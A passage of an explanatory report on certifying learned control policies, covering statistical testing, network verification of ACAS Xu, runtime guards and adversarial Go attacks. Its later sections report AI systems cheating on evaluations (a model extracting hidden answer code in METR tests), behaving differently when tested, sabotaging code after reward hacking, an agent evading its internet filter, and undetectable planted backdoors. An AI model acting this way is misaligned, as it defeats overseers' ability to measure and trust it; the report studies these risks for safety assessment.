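The assessor doesn't know a, so takes the value that makes this fraction smallest. Setting the derivative to zero gives (1 − t)a² + 2ta − t = 0, which has the solution a = √t/(1 + √t). At that point the fraction equals 2a, so the chance of passing n more courses is at least

$$\frac{2\sqrt{t}}{1+\sqrt{t}}$$

The middle column of the table gives this result for three values of t. The last column applies the same method to a walker that must cross 100 times as many courses in use as in the tests.

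| Probability of perfection before the tests | Worst-case chance of no fall in as many courses again | Worst-case chance of no fall in 100 times as many |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 97% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 83% | 52% |
| 0.01 | 18% | 1% |

In the worst case, the assessor's doubt is all about one kind of imperfect walker, which is good enough to have a fair chance of passing the tests but bad enough to fall later. With t at 0.5 and 2,995 tests, this walker falls about three times in 10,000 courses and has a 41% chance of passing the tests.

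The formula no longer depends on the number of tests. With t at 0.5, a thousand failure-free courses give at least an 83% chance of getting through the next thousand without failure, and a million give the same minimum chance for the next million. An authority could therefore approve a few machines first and let the fleet grow as they walked without falling, so that the next period of use was never much longer than the failure-free record so far. A single fall would invalidate the argument, because it would show that the walker was not perfect.

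Testing helps much less when a product is used far more than it was tested. As the last column shows, the guarantee then drops almost to t, the belief the assessor started with. A walker installed in 10,000 machines would soon reach this point, and its guarantee would depend almost entirely on how good the reasons for that belief were.

If the assessor gives the walker no chance of being perfect, the worst-case guarantee is zero, however many tests the walker has passed. Many statisticians would instead start by treating every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n passes, the chance of passing n more courses is then (n + 1)/(2n + 1), or about 50%. This is much higher than the 18% in the last row, but only because the statistician has assumed how likely each value of p is for an imperfect walker, which the conservative method does not.

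### What belief an open-ended run could justify

The developer of the aircraft fuel software could support a high t with traceable code and independent reviews of it. Neither is available for a POET walker's weights. POET also selects walkers by score rather than for perfection, so a walker that sometimes falls can survive if its average is good.

The training log is much more useful as a reason to lower t than as a reason to raise it. If the log contains no double gaps, there is a specific reason to doubt that the walker can cross them. Finding 500 of them in the log shows that the walker had the chance to learn, but not that it learned to cross every double gap in the domain.

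The developer could try to justify t by counting. Suppose it wants to claim that at least 90% of its training runs produce a walker that falls less than once in 100,000 courses. For 95% confidence, it would need at least 29 runs, all of them good, and about 300,000 courses without a fall to classify each walker. That amounts to 8.7 million courses and about 290 days of training on the machine POET used. Even then, it would have shown only that the walkers fall very rarely, not that they never fall. To certify a single walker, it would make more sense to run that walker on all 8.7 million courses.

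A developer could also argue from what the walker can sense and what its training rewarded, along the lines of Hubinger's training rationale. This takes far fewer resources than counting, but it supports only modest values of t until we can reliably predict what a network will learn.

It isn't obvious that a learned policy can be perfect. A walker is perfect if it crosses every course in its domain without falling, and this might be possible on a flat warehouse floor, where every stride is much like the last. For the network that finds a fighter in a camera image, perfection may be impossible, because an image taken through cloud may not contain enough information to locate the aircraft. In that case, any network would sometimes be wrong, however its developer had trained it.

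The mathematics can be adapted to products that are nearly perfect. Let t now be the probability that the policy fails on no more than a tiny share ε of cases. The worst-case chance of n more successes is then at least

$$(1-\epsilon)^n\,\frac{2\sqrt{t}}{1+\sqrt{t}}$$

With t at 0.5, ε at one in 100,000 and 2,995 tests, this comes to 80%, compared with 83% for true perfection, so dropping the requirement of perfection changes the result very little. The hard part is still justifying t. Good reasons for it are more likely to come from a narrow operating domain and a close analysis of the frozen network than from the history of an open-ended run.

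### Britain's two legs

British nuclear regulation already combines evidence of what the developer did with an examination of the result. The plant operator must provide both when a safety system depends significantly on software, according to *Compliance with Standards or Claim-based Justification?* (Guerra and Sheridan, 2014), which draws on the regulator's 2006 safety principles.

The first leg is *production excellence*. The developer has to follow accepted standards from the first specification to the finished system, have a proper quality assurance programme, and test every function. The second leg is *independent confidence-building*. A team with no ties to the supplier checks the final software, preferably by different methods, and assesses the test programme. If the assessors find a weakness in how the developer worked, the operator has to add measures aimed at that weakness. Both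 legs have to be stronger for systems that must be more reliable.

The two legs differ in who does the work, and each contains both process evidence and product evidence. Production excellence includes tests of the product, and the independent team examines the design process as well as the software. For a POET walker, the developer's own tests would belong to the first leg, and the authority's 2,995 courses would belong to the second.

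Guerra and Sheridan, who assess such systems for a living, argue that both kinds of evidence are useful even when one failure in ten demands would be tolerable. They compare two smart instruments (sensors with built-in software) that are both missing much of their paperwork. One manufacturer worked carefully, but 20 years ago, and has since lost documents and staff. The assessors can make up for these losses with code analysis, black-box tests and records of how the instrument has performed in service. The other manufacturer worked haphazardly and didn't keep track of its versions. Its test results may look just as good, but nobody can be sure which version of the instrument they belong to, and this may be enough to make the whole case for the instrument fail.

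They conclude that assessing the product also requires some knowledge of the process, including at least a general understanding of how the developer worked and confidence in the developer's version control. Version control is easy for a frozen network, because the authority can compare a checksum of the weights file it tested with a checksum of the file in each machine. The authority can also get a general understanding of an open-ended run if the developer has kept the log, even though no one could have written that log in advance.

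British operators sometimes have to use a component whose development nobody outside the developer can examine, such as a PC running Windows. Guerra and Sheridan describe a method for such components in which the assessors work out every way the component could fail and what each failure would do to the plant, then add protection around it. The method is typically used only where one failure in ten demands is acceptable. A manufacturer that had lost the records of its training run could treat the walker the same way, for example by keeping it behind a barrier where a fall would hurt nobody.

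### Attaching process arguments to product evidence

Habli and colleagues set out a way to decide how much process evidence is enough. Like Rushby, they doubt that a good process is enough to show a low failure rate. They cite John McDermid's assessment, which he didn't regard as conclusive, that the evidence doesn't support the assumption that stricter processes produce software with lower failure rates.

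Their main argument is about the product, and begins with a claim about a particular danger, supported by tests and analysis. They attach a separate argument about the process to each piece of evidence, giving reasons to trust it. For black-box tests, this argument has to show that the testers were competent and independent of the designers, that they covered every safety requirement and ran the final code on the real hardware, and that each test traces to a requirement. The more the main argument relies on a piece of evidence, the more rigorous the process behind it has to be.

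For the warehouse walker, the main claim would be that it falls on fewer than one course in a thousand, and the evidence would be its 2,995 passes. The attached argument would have to show that:

- the courses came at random from the stated operating domain;
- nobody used them in training;
- the authority tested only this walker, or corrected for the others;
- the simulator is close enough to the real floor;
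- the machines in the warehouse contain the weights that passed.

The manufacturer could establish all of these points for a walker whose log had been lost, because none of them is about POET's training. This supports the view that examining the product can be enough when the required failure rate is modest.

The training log becomes evidence when the manufacturer offers it as a reason to skip a test. Suppose double gaps are hard to build on a real floor, and the manufacturer cites the walker's long practice on simulated ones as a reason to build only a few. The main argument now relies on the log, so the manufacturer has to show that the log is genuine and complete, and that practice on simulated gaps makes a fall on real ones less likely. Kelly (2014), in *Software Certification*, calls it sensible to combine standards with a case for the particular product. An open-ended run has no established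 standard to follow, so the manufacturer would have to make this part of the case from scratch.

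## Proving a frozen policy correct, or proving a guard around it

Tests sample only some of the situations a policy may meet. If an assessor could check every situation, it would no longer matter how many candidates the developer tried or whether the test cases had leaked into training. Assessors can come unusually close to this kind of complete check in aircraft collision avoidance, because engineers have a table that gives the right answer for millions of situations.

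### A table of right answers

ACAS X is a family of systems that warn of possible midair collisions and advise how to avoid them. It is meant to replace TCAS, which all large airliners now carry. The version for uncrewed aircraft, ACAS Xu, chooses among five advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

Engineers did not write rules for when to give each advisory. They built a model of an encounter between two aircraft and set penalties for near-collisions and for unnecessary alerts. A computer then worked backwards from the moment when the aircraft are closest, and calculated a score Q for each advisory a in each situation s:

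$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

R is the immediate reward, which is negative for a near-collision or an alert, and P is the probability that the situation changes from s to s′. The system gives the advisory with the best score.

The resulting table is too big for an aircraft's computer. The raw scores take up hundreds of gigabytes. Even after engineers thinned out the ACAS Xu table by a factor of about 180, it needs more than two gigabytes, but a current flight management computer has about half a gigabyte of memory. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, trained neural networks to reproduce the scores, and in simulation the networks performed as well as the table. An early prototype used 45 small networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory and the time until the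 aircraft reach the same height. Together they take up less than three megabytes.

The table can serve as the specification for these networks, because the right output in any listed situation is whatever the table contains. But the table is only as good as the model and penalties used to build it. If the engineers had assumed that aircraft respond to advisories faster than they do, the table would contain bad advice, and a network that matched it perfectly would give the same bad advice.

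### How Reluplex searches for a counterexample

The entries in the table are separate points, but a real aircraft can be anywhere between them. Testers had already run the collision avoidance logic through 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if none had failed, Langford's formula would only bound the failure rate at about two in a million. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) set out to prove statements about every input in a continuous range. Their program searches for an input that breaks the statement, and it proves the statement if it can show that no such input exists.

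The search is hard because each node of the network adds up its weighted inputs and applies a function called *ReLU*, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Without ReLU, the network would be a set of linear equations, which a standard algorithm called the simplex method solves efficiently. With ReLU, each node is either active (it passes on its sum) or inactive (it outputs zero). An ACAS Xu network has 300 such nodes, so there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, far too many to solve one at a time.

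Reluplex lets some of the equations be wrong for a while and repairs them one by one. Katz and colleagues demonstrate this on a network with one input x, one output y and two hidden nodes. Write a and b for what the hidden nodes receive, and A and B for what they pass on:

$$a=x,\quad b=-x,\quad A=\max(0,a),\quad B=\max(0,b),\quad y=A+B$$

Can an input between 0 and 1 give an output between 0.5 and 1? Reluplex starts with every value at zero.

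| Repair | x | a | A | b | B | y | What is still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
| Raise y, and A with it | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A should equal max(0, a) |
| Raise a | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | a should equal x |
| Raise x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | b should equal −x |
| Lower b | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | nothing |

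The answer is yes, for example when x is 0.5. If an output of 0.5 were dangerous, the assessor would now have a counterexample.

A slightly harder question on the same network shows how a proof works. Let x lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and ask whether y can reach 1.2. Both a and b lie between −1 and 1, so A and B lie between 0 and 1, and these limits alone would allow y to be as large as 2. They are too loose because A and B can't both be 1 for the same x. Reluplex deals with this by splitting the problem in two:

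- If a is zero or more, then b is zero or less, so B is 0 and y equals x, which is at most 1.
- If a is negative, then A is 0 and y equals −x, which is also at most 1.

Neither case reaches 1.2, so no input does.

Every split can double the work, so Reluplex splits on a node only after repairing it five times. In the ACAS Xu networks, after it had split on about a tenth of the nodes, the limits often settled the rest. Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

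### What the ten properties established

Katz and colleagues tried to prove ten properties of the prototype networks.

| Property | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder far away and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays within a fixed limit | 45 | proved for 41, ran out of time on 4 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | proved for 1, false for 35 |
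| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | proved |
| 4. Intruder straight ahead, flying away more slowly: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | proved |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proved |
| 6. Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | ran out of time |
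| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | false |
| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | proved |
| 10. Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved |

The counterexample to property 8 confirmed that the network disagreed with the table, as simulations had already suggested, and the researchers planned to retrain it. They kept the networks that broke property 2 because those networks tend to repeat their previous advisory, which the researchers judged acceptable. That judgment may well be right, but an authority should be wary when a developer drops a requirement after the product has failed it.

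The proofs cover less than the list might suggest. Reluplex couldn't finish checking property 7, which applies to every input its network can receive. Property 3 applies to about one part in 40 million of that range. This part contains some of the most dangerous situations, so the proof is more useful than the fraction suggests, but it doesn't cover the rest of the range. Property 3 also doesn't specify which way to turn, so a useless network that always advised "strong left" would satisfy properties 3 and 4.

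Proving all ten properties does not prove that the aircraft will avoid a collision. That requires analysing the whole loop, in which each advisory changes the aircraft's path and the new position leads to another advisory. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) analysed this loop and found the system unsafe, even under the generous assumptions that the sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed every advisory instantly, and the intruder flew in a straight line.

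### Network verification in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have compared verification tools since 2020 in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. In the 2025 round, teams had to choose their tools' settings before the organisers published the final test sets, so they could not tune the tools on those sets (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

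*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the tools' progress. The ACAS Xu properties, one of which (property 6) took Reluplex 50 hours to prove, are now a standard benchmark of 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds each. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 problems in the main track, 1,982 with proofs and 1,182 with counterexamples. It calculates bounds quickly on a graphics processor and splits the problem where they are too loose, much as in the question about 1.2. Tools of this kind also did best in 2025.

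The networks have also grown, and one photograph classifier in the competition has 138 million parameters. But most of the properties for such networks are narrow. A typical one is that the label of one particular image stays the same when its pixels change slightly. Proving this doesn't show whether the network would recognise a different photograph. Even these narrow problems can be too hard. Given 1,000 seconds per problem, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 problems on six image networks trained to be provably robust. The competition's vision transformers, which share their basic design with large language models, have only two or three layers and label about 60% of images correctly.

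Verification tools have bugs too. NeuralSAT came fourth in the competition, but 94 of its answers were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner had one such answer, and the runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although its developers call it "vibe-coded", which usually means a language model wrote much of the code. An authority that relied on any of these tools would have to qualify it or check its answers. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. A claim that no counterexample exists is harder to check, and the organisers would like tools to eventually produce proofs that other programs can verify.

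### Safety Nets

An assessor who has a complete table of right answers doesn't need such tools and can run the network on every entry. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) did this in a German Aerospace Center study, *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, for two simplified, open-source versions of ACAS X, one for horizontal and one for vertical advice.

1. They trained the networks on the whole table.
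2. They ran each network at every grid point and compared its advisory with the table's.
3. They stored every point where the network was wrong, with the right advisory, in a smaller table called the safety net.
4. In use, the system rounds the situation to the nearest grid point and looks there first. It uses the network only if the safety net has no entry for that point.

The networks were right at 99.65% of the grid points in the horizontal system and 97.77% in the vertical one. With the safety net, both systems match the original table at every point.

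This method avoids several difficulties with testing. Christensen and colleagues trained and tested on the same data, and kept the best of five training runs for each network. Either practice would weaken a statistical test, but here there are no unseen grid points on which the network could do worse. A bad network only makes the safety net larger, so the training history doesn't matter, and a network from open-ended training would be just as acceptable.

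The guarantee covers only the grid points, not the situations between them. The horizontal grid has 41 values for the intruder's bearing, about nine degrees apart if they are evenly spaced. The system rounds its inputs to the nearest grid point, so the network receives only inputs that were checked, but the advisory for that point may not be right for the real position. The original systems handle this by interpolating between scores. An earlier Safety Nets study (2021) divided the inputs into 304,000 boxes and used verification tools to check agreement throughout each one. It held both aircraft's speeds constant and considered only one value for the time to closest approach.

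The savings in memory are less certain than the guarantee. Christensen and colleagues report 4.76 mebibytes for the horizontal system and 222.83 for the vertical one, compared with at least 4,096 for an ACAS X table. This makes them at least 860 and 18 times smaller, respectively. But the simplified horizontal system has only about 2.15 million grid points, so a plain list of its advisories, at one byte each, would take about two mebibytes, less than half as much as its Safety Net. Compression would be more useful for the full ACAS Xu, which the researchers estimate would have about 1.2 billion situations in each part of the table. They present their results as a demonstration of the method, not an estimate of a certified system's size.

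### A full specification and a few prohibitions

Open-ended training usually has no such table. A POET walker has 24 inputs, and a grid with only ten values for each would have 10²⁴ points. At a billion points per second, checking them would take about 32 million years. Even with a much coarser grid, nobody would know the right four motor commands for each point. A developer who had that table could train a network to copy it and would have little need for open-ended training.

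The manufacturer can still write prohibitions, such as that the network must never drive the knee motor forward when the joint is already at its limit. This is a statement about inputs and outputs, like the ten ACAS Xu properties, and the walker's network is small enough that current tools have a good chance of proving it. The assessor doesn't need to know the ideal gait or how the walker learned its own.

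Unlike a full specification, prohibitions don't require the policy to do its job, so a walker that never moves will satisfy most of them. A network can also satisfy every prohibition and still cause harm its designers didn't foresee. The manufacturer would therefore use proofs for the few things that must never happen and tests for everything else.

"The walker must never fall" is a much harder prohibition to prove, because a fall depends on many commands in a row and on how the body and the ground respond. The assessor needs a mathematical model of both, and the proof holds only as far as the model is accurate. VNN-COMP includes nine control tasks that combine the network with a model of the machine and require the tools to prove safety for every state within set limits. These machines have two to six state variables. A walker with two jointed legs on rough ground has many more, and its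 motion changes abruptly whenever a foot touches down.

### Putting a guard around the policy

The manufacturer may not have to prove anything about the network if a simpler device can take over before the walker causes harm. Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed this idea in the 1990s as the *Simplex architecture*. A complex controller normally runs the system, and a monitor determines when to switch to a simple fallback that engineers can verify. The standards body ASTM International published a version for uncrewed aircraft in 2017 as F3269, and later extended it to other aircraft. The monitor, the switch and the fallback need strong assurance, but the complex controller can have much less.

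*Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Systems for Safety Critical Applications in Aerospace* (Sherifi, 2024) recommends this arrangement for policies that learn from rewards, with a backup that meets existing standards. One of the suggested monitors checks the network's confidence, which is a weak safeguard on its own because a network can be confident and wrong. A monitor with its own sensors doesn't depend on that confidence.

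The F-16 already has a guard around its human pilot, a controller that nobody can verify. Its ground collision avoidance system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up. It works the same way however the pilot was trained. The US Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots.

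Learned policies have flown under a similar arrangement in the X-62A, an F-16 modified for experiments. They first flew it in December 2022, and in September 2023 they flew it in mock dogfights against a human-piloted F-16. Safety pilots on board could switch the policies off, but DARPA, the US defence research agency that ran the programme, said they never had to do so during the dogfights. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights, which would be very hard to do as quickly under ordinary certification. The flights are good evidence that an authority can let unproven policies fly under tight restrictions, but much weaker evidence about safety in routine use. After 21 flights without an accident, the accident rate could still be as high as one in seven flights, at 95% confidence.

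### Three conditions for a guard

A guard can replace proof about the policy only if it detects danger in time, has a safe fallback, and has the authority to switch to it.

**Detecting danger in time.** Imagine a walker heading for the top of a staircase at its top speed v. The guard checks its position every T seconds, takes L seconds to react, and can slow the walker at a rate b. It has to step in while the distance to the stairs is still at least

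$$d = v(T+L) + \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

d is about 1.6 metres at a speed of 1.5 metres per second, with checks every 0.1 seconds, a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking at 1 metre per second squared. The formula doesn't include the network, so if something other than the network enforces the top speed, the guarantee holds for any network the manufacturer installs, including later replacements.

The backups in the Airbus A340's fuel system did not meet this condition because they waited for a signal that never came. The runway system that Paul and colleagues describe has a related weakness, because it would miss a mistake shared by all three of its vision systems.

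A guard needs a safe fallback. The braking formula assumes that the walker can stop without falling over, but it can't do so in the middle of a jump, when cutting the power would only make it fall. The guard would have to prevent the jump, which means stepping in earlier and more often. On Air France flight 447 in 2009, the fallback was to hand control to the crew, and it was not safe. Ice blocked the aircraft's airspeed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot correctly switched itself off. The readings confused the crew, who stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died.

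**Authority to switch.** In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking system, which Uber disabled whenever Uber's computer was driving. The computer calculated 1.3 seconds before the impact that the car needed to brake hard, but Uber had not allowed it to make emergency stops because the company wanted to avoid erratic braking. Uber left emergency braking to the person behind the wheel, who was not watching the road.

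Giving a guard more authority has its own risks. MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, pushed the plane's nose down because of a false sensor reading. A guard that can override the policy therefore needs the same scrutiny as any other critical system, including an analysis of what happens if it acts when it shouldn't. The policy also mustn't be able to get around the guard, as the OpenAI agent got around its internet filter.

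### How much a guard can save

When all three conditions hold, the policy needs much less evidence. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, describe an automatic landing system whose neural network finds the runway but never moves the controls. Conventionally certified subsystems limit and monitor its output. In their illustrative analysis, the network may miss the runway on one approach in 10,000, a rate that testing can confirm. They argue that an assessor can verify such a network using only the model and separate test data, although they also advise developers to keep training records.

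If a policy needs rescuing once in 10,000 hours and the guard fails in one rescue out of 100,000, the combination fails about once in a billion hours, which is aviation's target for catastrophes. But the guard's failure rate has to be estimated from the situations in which the policy gets into trouble. If fog blinds both the policy's cameras and the guard's, the guard will fail most often when the policy needs it. Open-ended training makes this rate harder to estimate, because the resulting policies may get into situations in which nobody thought to test the guard. A guard whose proof covers every possible command, like the braking rule, avoids this problem, provided its sensors and brakes work.

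Guards also work only against dangers that somebody can describe and measure. The distance to a staircase is easy to measure. A simple monitor that recognises bad medical advice from a language-model agent is much harder to build, because it would need nearly as much medical knowledge as the agent. The agent's developer can still block particular actions, such as payments above a certain amount, but there may be no simple guard to certify for the advice itself.

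## Whether a frozen product can hide what training put into it

Where no proof or guard is available, the certificate for a frozen product depends on tests, which can miss rare behaviour. Suppose one walker never falls and another falls on one warehouse course in 100,000. The second walker has a 97% chance of crossing 2,995 random courses without a fall, so the two will probably get the same test result. If the second walker's training log contained something suspicious, an authority that ignored the log would miss its only warning. This is the main objection to certifying a product without looking at its history.

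The strength of the objection depends on why the behaviour is rare. The product may have a weakness that nobody has looked for. It may behave differently when it is being tested. Or somebody may have planted behaviour that appears only in response to a secret signal.

### A weakness nobody looked for

KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by playing against itself. As in POET's training, the challenge grows with the player, although the rules of Go stay the same. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its weights.

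Their first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers then prohibited KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games. When they repeated the training against this patched version, the new adversary learned a different attack. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring.

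KataGo looks ahead before each move, and a *visit* is one step of that search. With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, but the ring adversary beat it in 97.3% of 1,000 games. With ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Its estimate of its own chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. The adversary itself loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games and used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without computer help.

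Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang, Gleave and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the weakness before. In a forum thread, *Ars Technica article about go*, KataGo's developer, David Wu, says he believes that networks like KataGo's judge whether a group of stones is safe by doing something like walking along it and counting the open points beside it. On a ring the walk never ends, so the network counts the same points repeatedly and rates the ring as safe. Wu says that this faulty rule works on more than 99.9% of the data from natural games.

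An authority that tested KataGo on positions from ordinary games might therefore be right to certify that it misjudges fewer than one position in a thousand. The certificate would be no use against an opponent who steers every game towards the positions KataGo misjudges, because Langford's formula assumes that the tests resemble the conditions of use.

The records of KataGo's training might not have revealed the weakness. A count of large rings in the practice games would have been a strong warning, but only to someone who already suspected that rings were a problem. Wu had reason to suspect this, because a couple of years earlier he had tested finished networks and found that two other Go programs had great trouble with large rings. So even the early warning came from evidence about products.

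### How far the defences have come

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games from positions with rings. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). In one, they trained KataGo and an adversary against each other for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's network with a vision transformer. The table shows how often adversaries trained against each version won. The 47% comes from Wang, Gleave and colleagues, and the 27% from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI.

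| Defended program | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023, practice on rings | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more practice | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more practice | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, practice on newer attacks too | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

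All of these adversaries used rings. Another beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 visits with a completely different trick that gets KataGo to give away two stones for no reason.

The defences make attacks harder. One new adversary beat the nine-round version in 81% of games at 512 visits, but in only 4% at 4,096. The defended programs also do very well against attacks they trained on. KataGo's improved network never lost to the original ring adversary, so an authority that tried only the published attack would have seen a perfect score. But after further training against the new network, that adversary won 92% of its games.

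Later work has not settled whether the weakness can be fixed. *ResTNet* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) combined two types of network and cut the attack's success rate from 70% to 24%. But it tested only the old adversary, on 24 set openings, and its networks had learned from human games instead of self-play. The KataGo project released strong new networks in March and April 2026. Nobody appears to have published an attack on them, but this may only be because nobody has tried.

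Because the attack works on different types of network, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that only plays copies of itself may keep a faulty rule because neither player exposes it. If they are right, an assessor who knows that a new Go program learned by self-play should try rings first, and doesn't need a log of the training run to decide this.

### Behaviour that depends on being tested

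KataGo's weakness was always present, so testers could find it by looking in the right place. A behaviour that disappears during a test is much harder to find, and evolution can produce such behaviour without anybody intending it.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) recounts an experiment by Charles Ofria, who wanted to stop digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and mutate, from evolving to replicate faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed level for a while and then started to rise again.

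The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received them. Ofria switched to random inputs like those in the main environment. Organisms then evolved to use their faster way of replicating only some of the time. A mutant that used it half the time had an even chance of passing the test, after which it could replicate faster in the main environment. If Ofria had tested each mutant ten times, only about one in a thousand of these half-time mutants would have passed, but mutants that used the faster way more rarely would have had a better chance. He finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along lineages and removing any organism that became faster than its ancestors.

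The test determined which mutants survived, so it favoured any trait that helped a mutant pass, even though the organisms had no awareness of being tested. An authority can avoid this mistake by keeping its own tests out of training. But Ofria's eventual solution required a record of ancestry, which an assessor who received a single frozen organism would not have had.

Keeping the tests secret gives less protection with large language models, which can recognise a test they have never seen because they have learned what tests look like. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* that leading models could distinguish tests from real use much better than chance, though not as well as people. There is evidence that recognising a test sometimes changes a model's behaviour. According to the 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet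 4.5, the model misbehaved somewhat more often when Anthropic suppressed the internal signals associated with recognising tests.

Training history can warn an assessor that a model may behave well in some settings and badly in others. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, gave a model information about ways to cheat and then trained it on real programming tasks where cheating earned rewards. The model learned to cheat and began to misbehave in other ways, such as sabotaging research code. After ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts, it behaved well in chat-style tests but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. An assessor who knew the model had been rewarded for cheating would have had a good reason to test it as an agent too.

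### From 11 hours to over 270

Cheating can also make a test score almost meaningless. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of the software tasks it completes half the time, measured in hours of a skilled person's work. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

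METR estimated a time horizon of 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40) when it counted cheating as failure, as it normally does. When it discarded the attempts that involved cheating, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 because some of the most informative long tasks then had no data. When it counted cheating as success, the estimate was more than 270 hours. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

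An assessor who saw only which tasks had passed would have gotten the highest figure. To correct it, METR had to examine how the model reached its answers, but didn't need to know how OpenAI had trained it. So this part of the problem needs better evidence about the product.

METR finds it reassuring that the model's bad behaviour was so easy to see, since this suggests that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour too. But if a later model cheated much less, it might have become more honest or learned to avoid detection. METR says that a conventional evaluation before release cannot determine which, because telling the two apart requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

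### Planted behaviour

A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that a product shows only when it receives a secret signal. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a dishonest developer can give any classifier a backdoor that no practical amount of testing will find.

Their method uses a digital signature, the kind of code that lets a phone check that an update comes from its manufacturer. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid signature, but anyone can check one. The developer adds a signature check to the network. If the fine details of an input contain a valid signature, the network gives whatever answer the developer wants. Otherwise it gives the honest answer. Write h for the honest classifier, h̃ for the one with the backdoor, and n for the length of the key. For every examiner D that can run the product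 on inputs of its choice and finish in a reasonable time,

$$\left|\Pr[D^{h}=1]-\Pr[D^{\tilde h}=1]\right| \le \mathrm{negl}(n)$$

The left side is how much more often D answers "backdoor" for one product than for the other. The right side shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/n, so with a long enough key the examiner's verdict is nearly useless for telling the two products apart. If each test had one chance in 2¹²⁸ of containing a valid signature, a billion tests per second since the Big Bang would have had about one chance in 780 billion of finding one.

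The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, which most cryptographers believe. It also assumes that the examiner can only run the product, since someone who inspected the network might notice the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues have another theorem for an examiner who can see all the weights and the training data. It covers simple networks whose first layer keeps its random starting weights. The developer draws those weights from a distribution that looks random but contains a secret pattern, and trains the rest honestly. Finding the pattern would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is too hard for any computer. POET adjusts all of a walker's weights, so this second theorem doesn't cover its walkers.

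These theorems concern hidden behaviour that a developer could plant, and nobody plants anything in an honest POET run. Training has no secret key, and checking signatures would not raise a walker's score, so there is no reason to expect a signature check to appear by accident. Ecoffet and colleagues describe a more likely source of hidden behaviour. They distinguish what the experimenter wants, what the search rewards, and what a product that can itself learn comes to pursue. In open-ended search, the rewards are often only a guess about what will lead to something useful, which leaves more room for these three to diverge. Behaviour that arises this way may be hard to find, but the theorems don't show that it is impossible to find.

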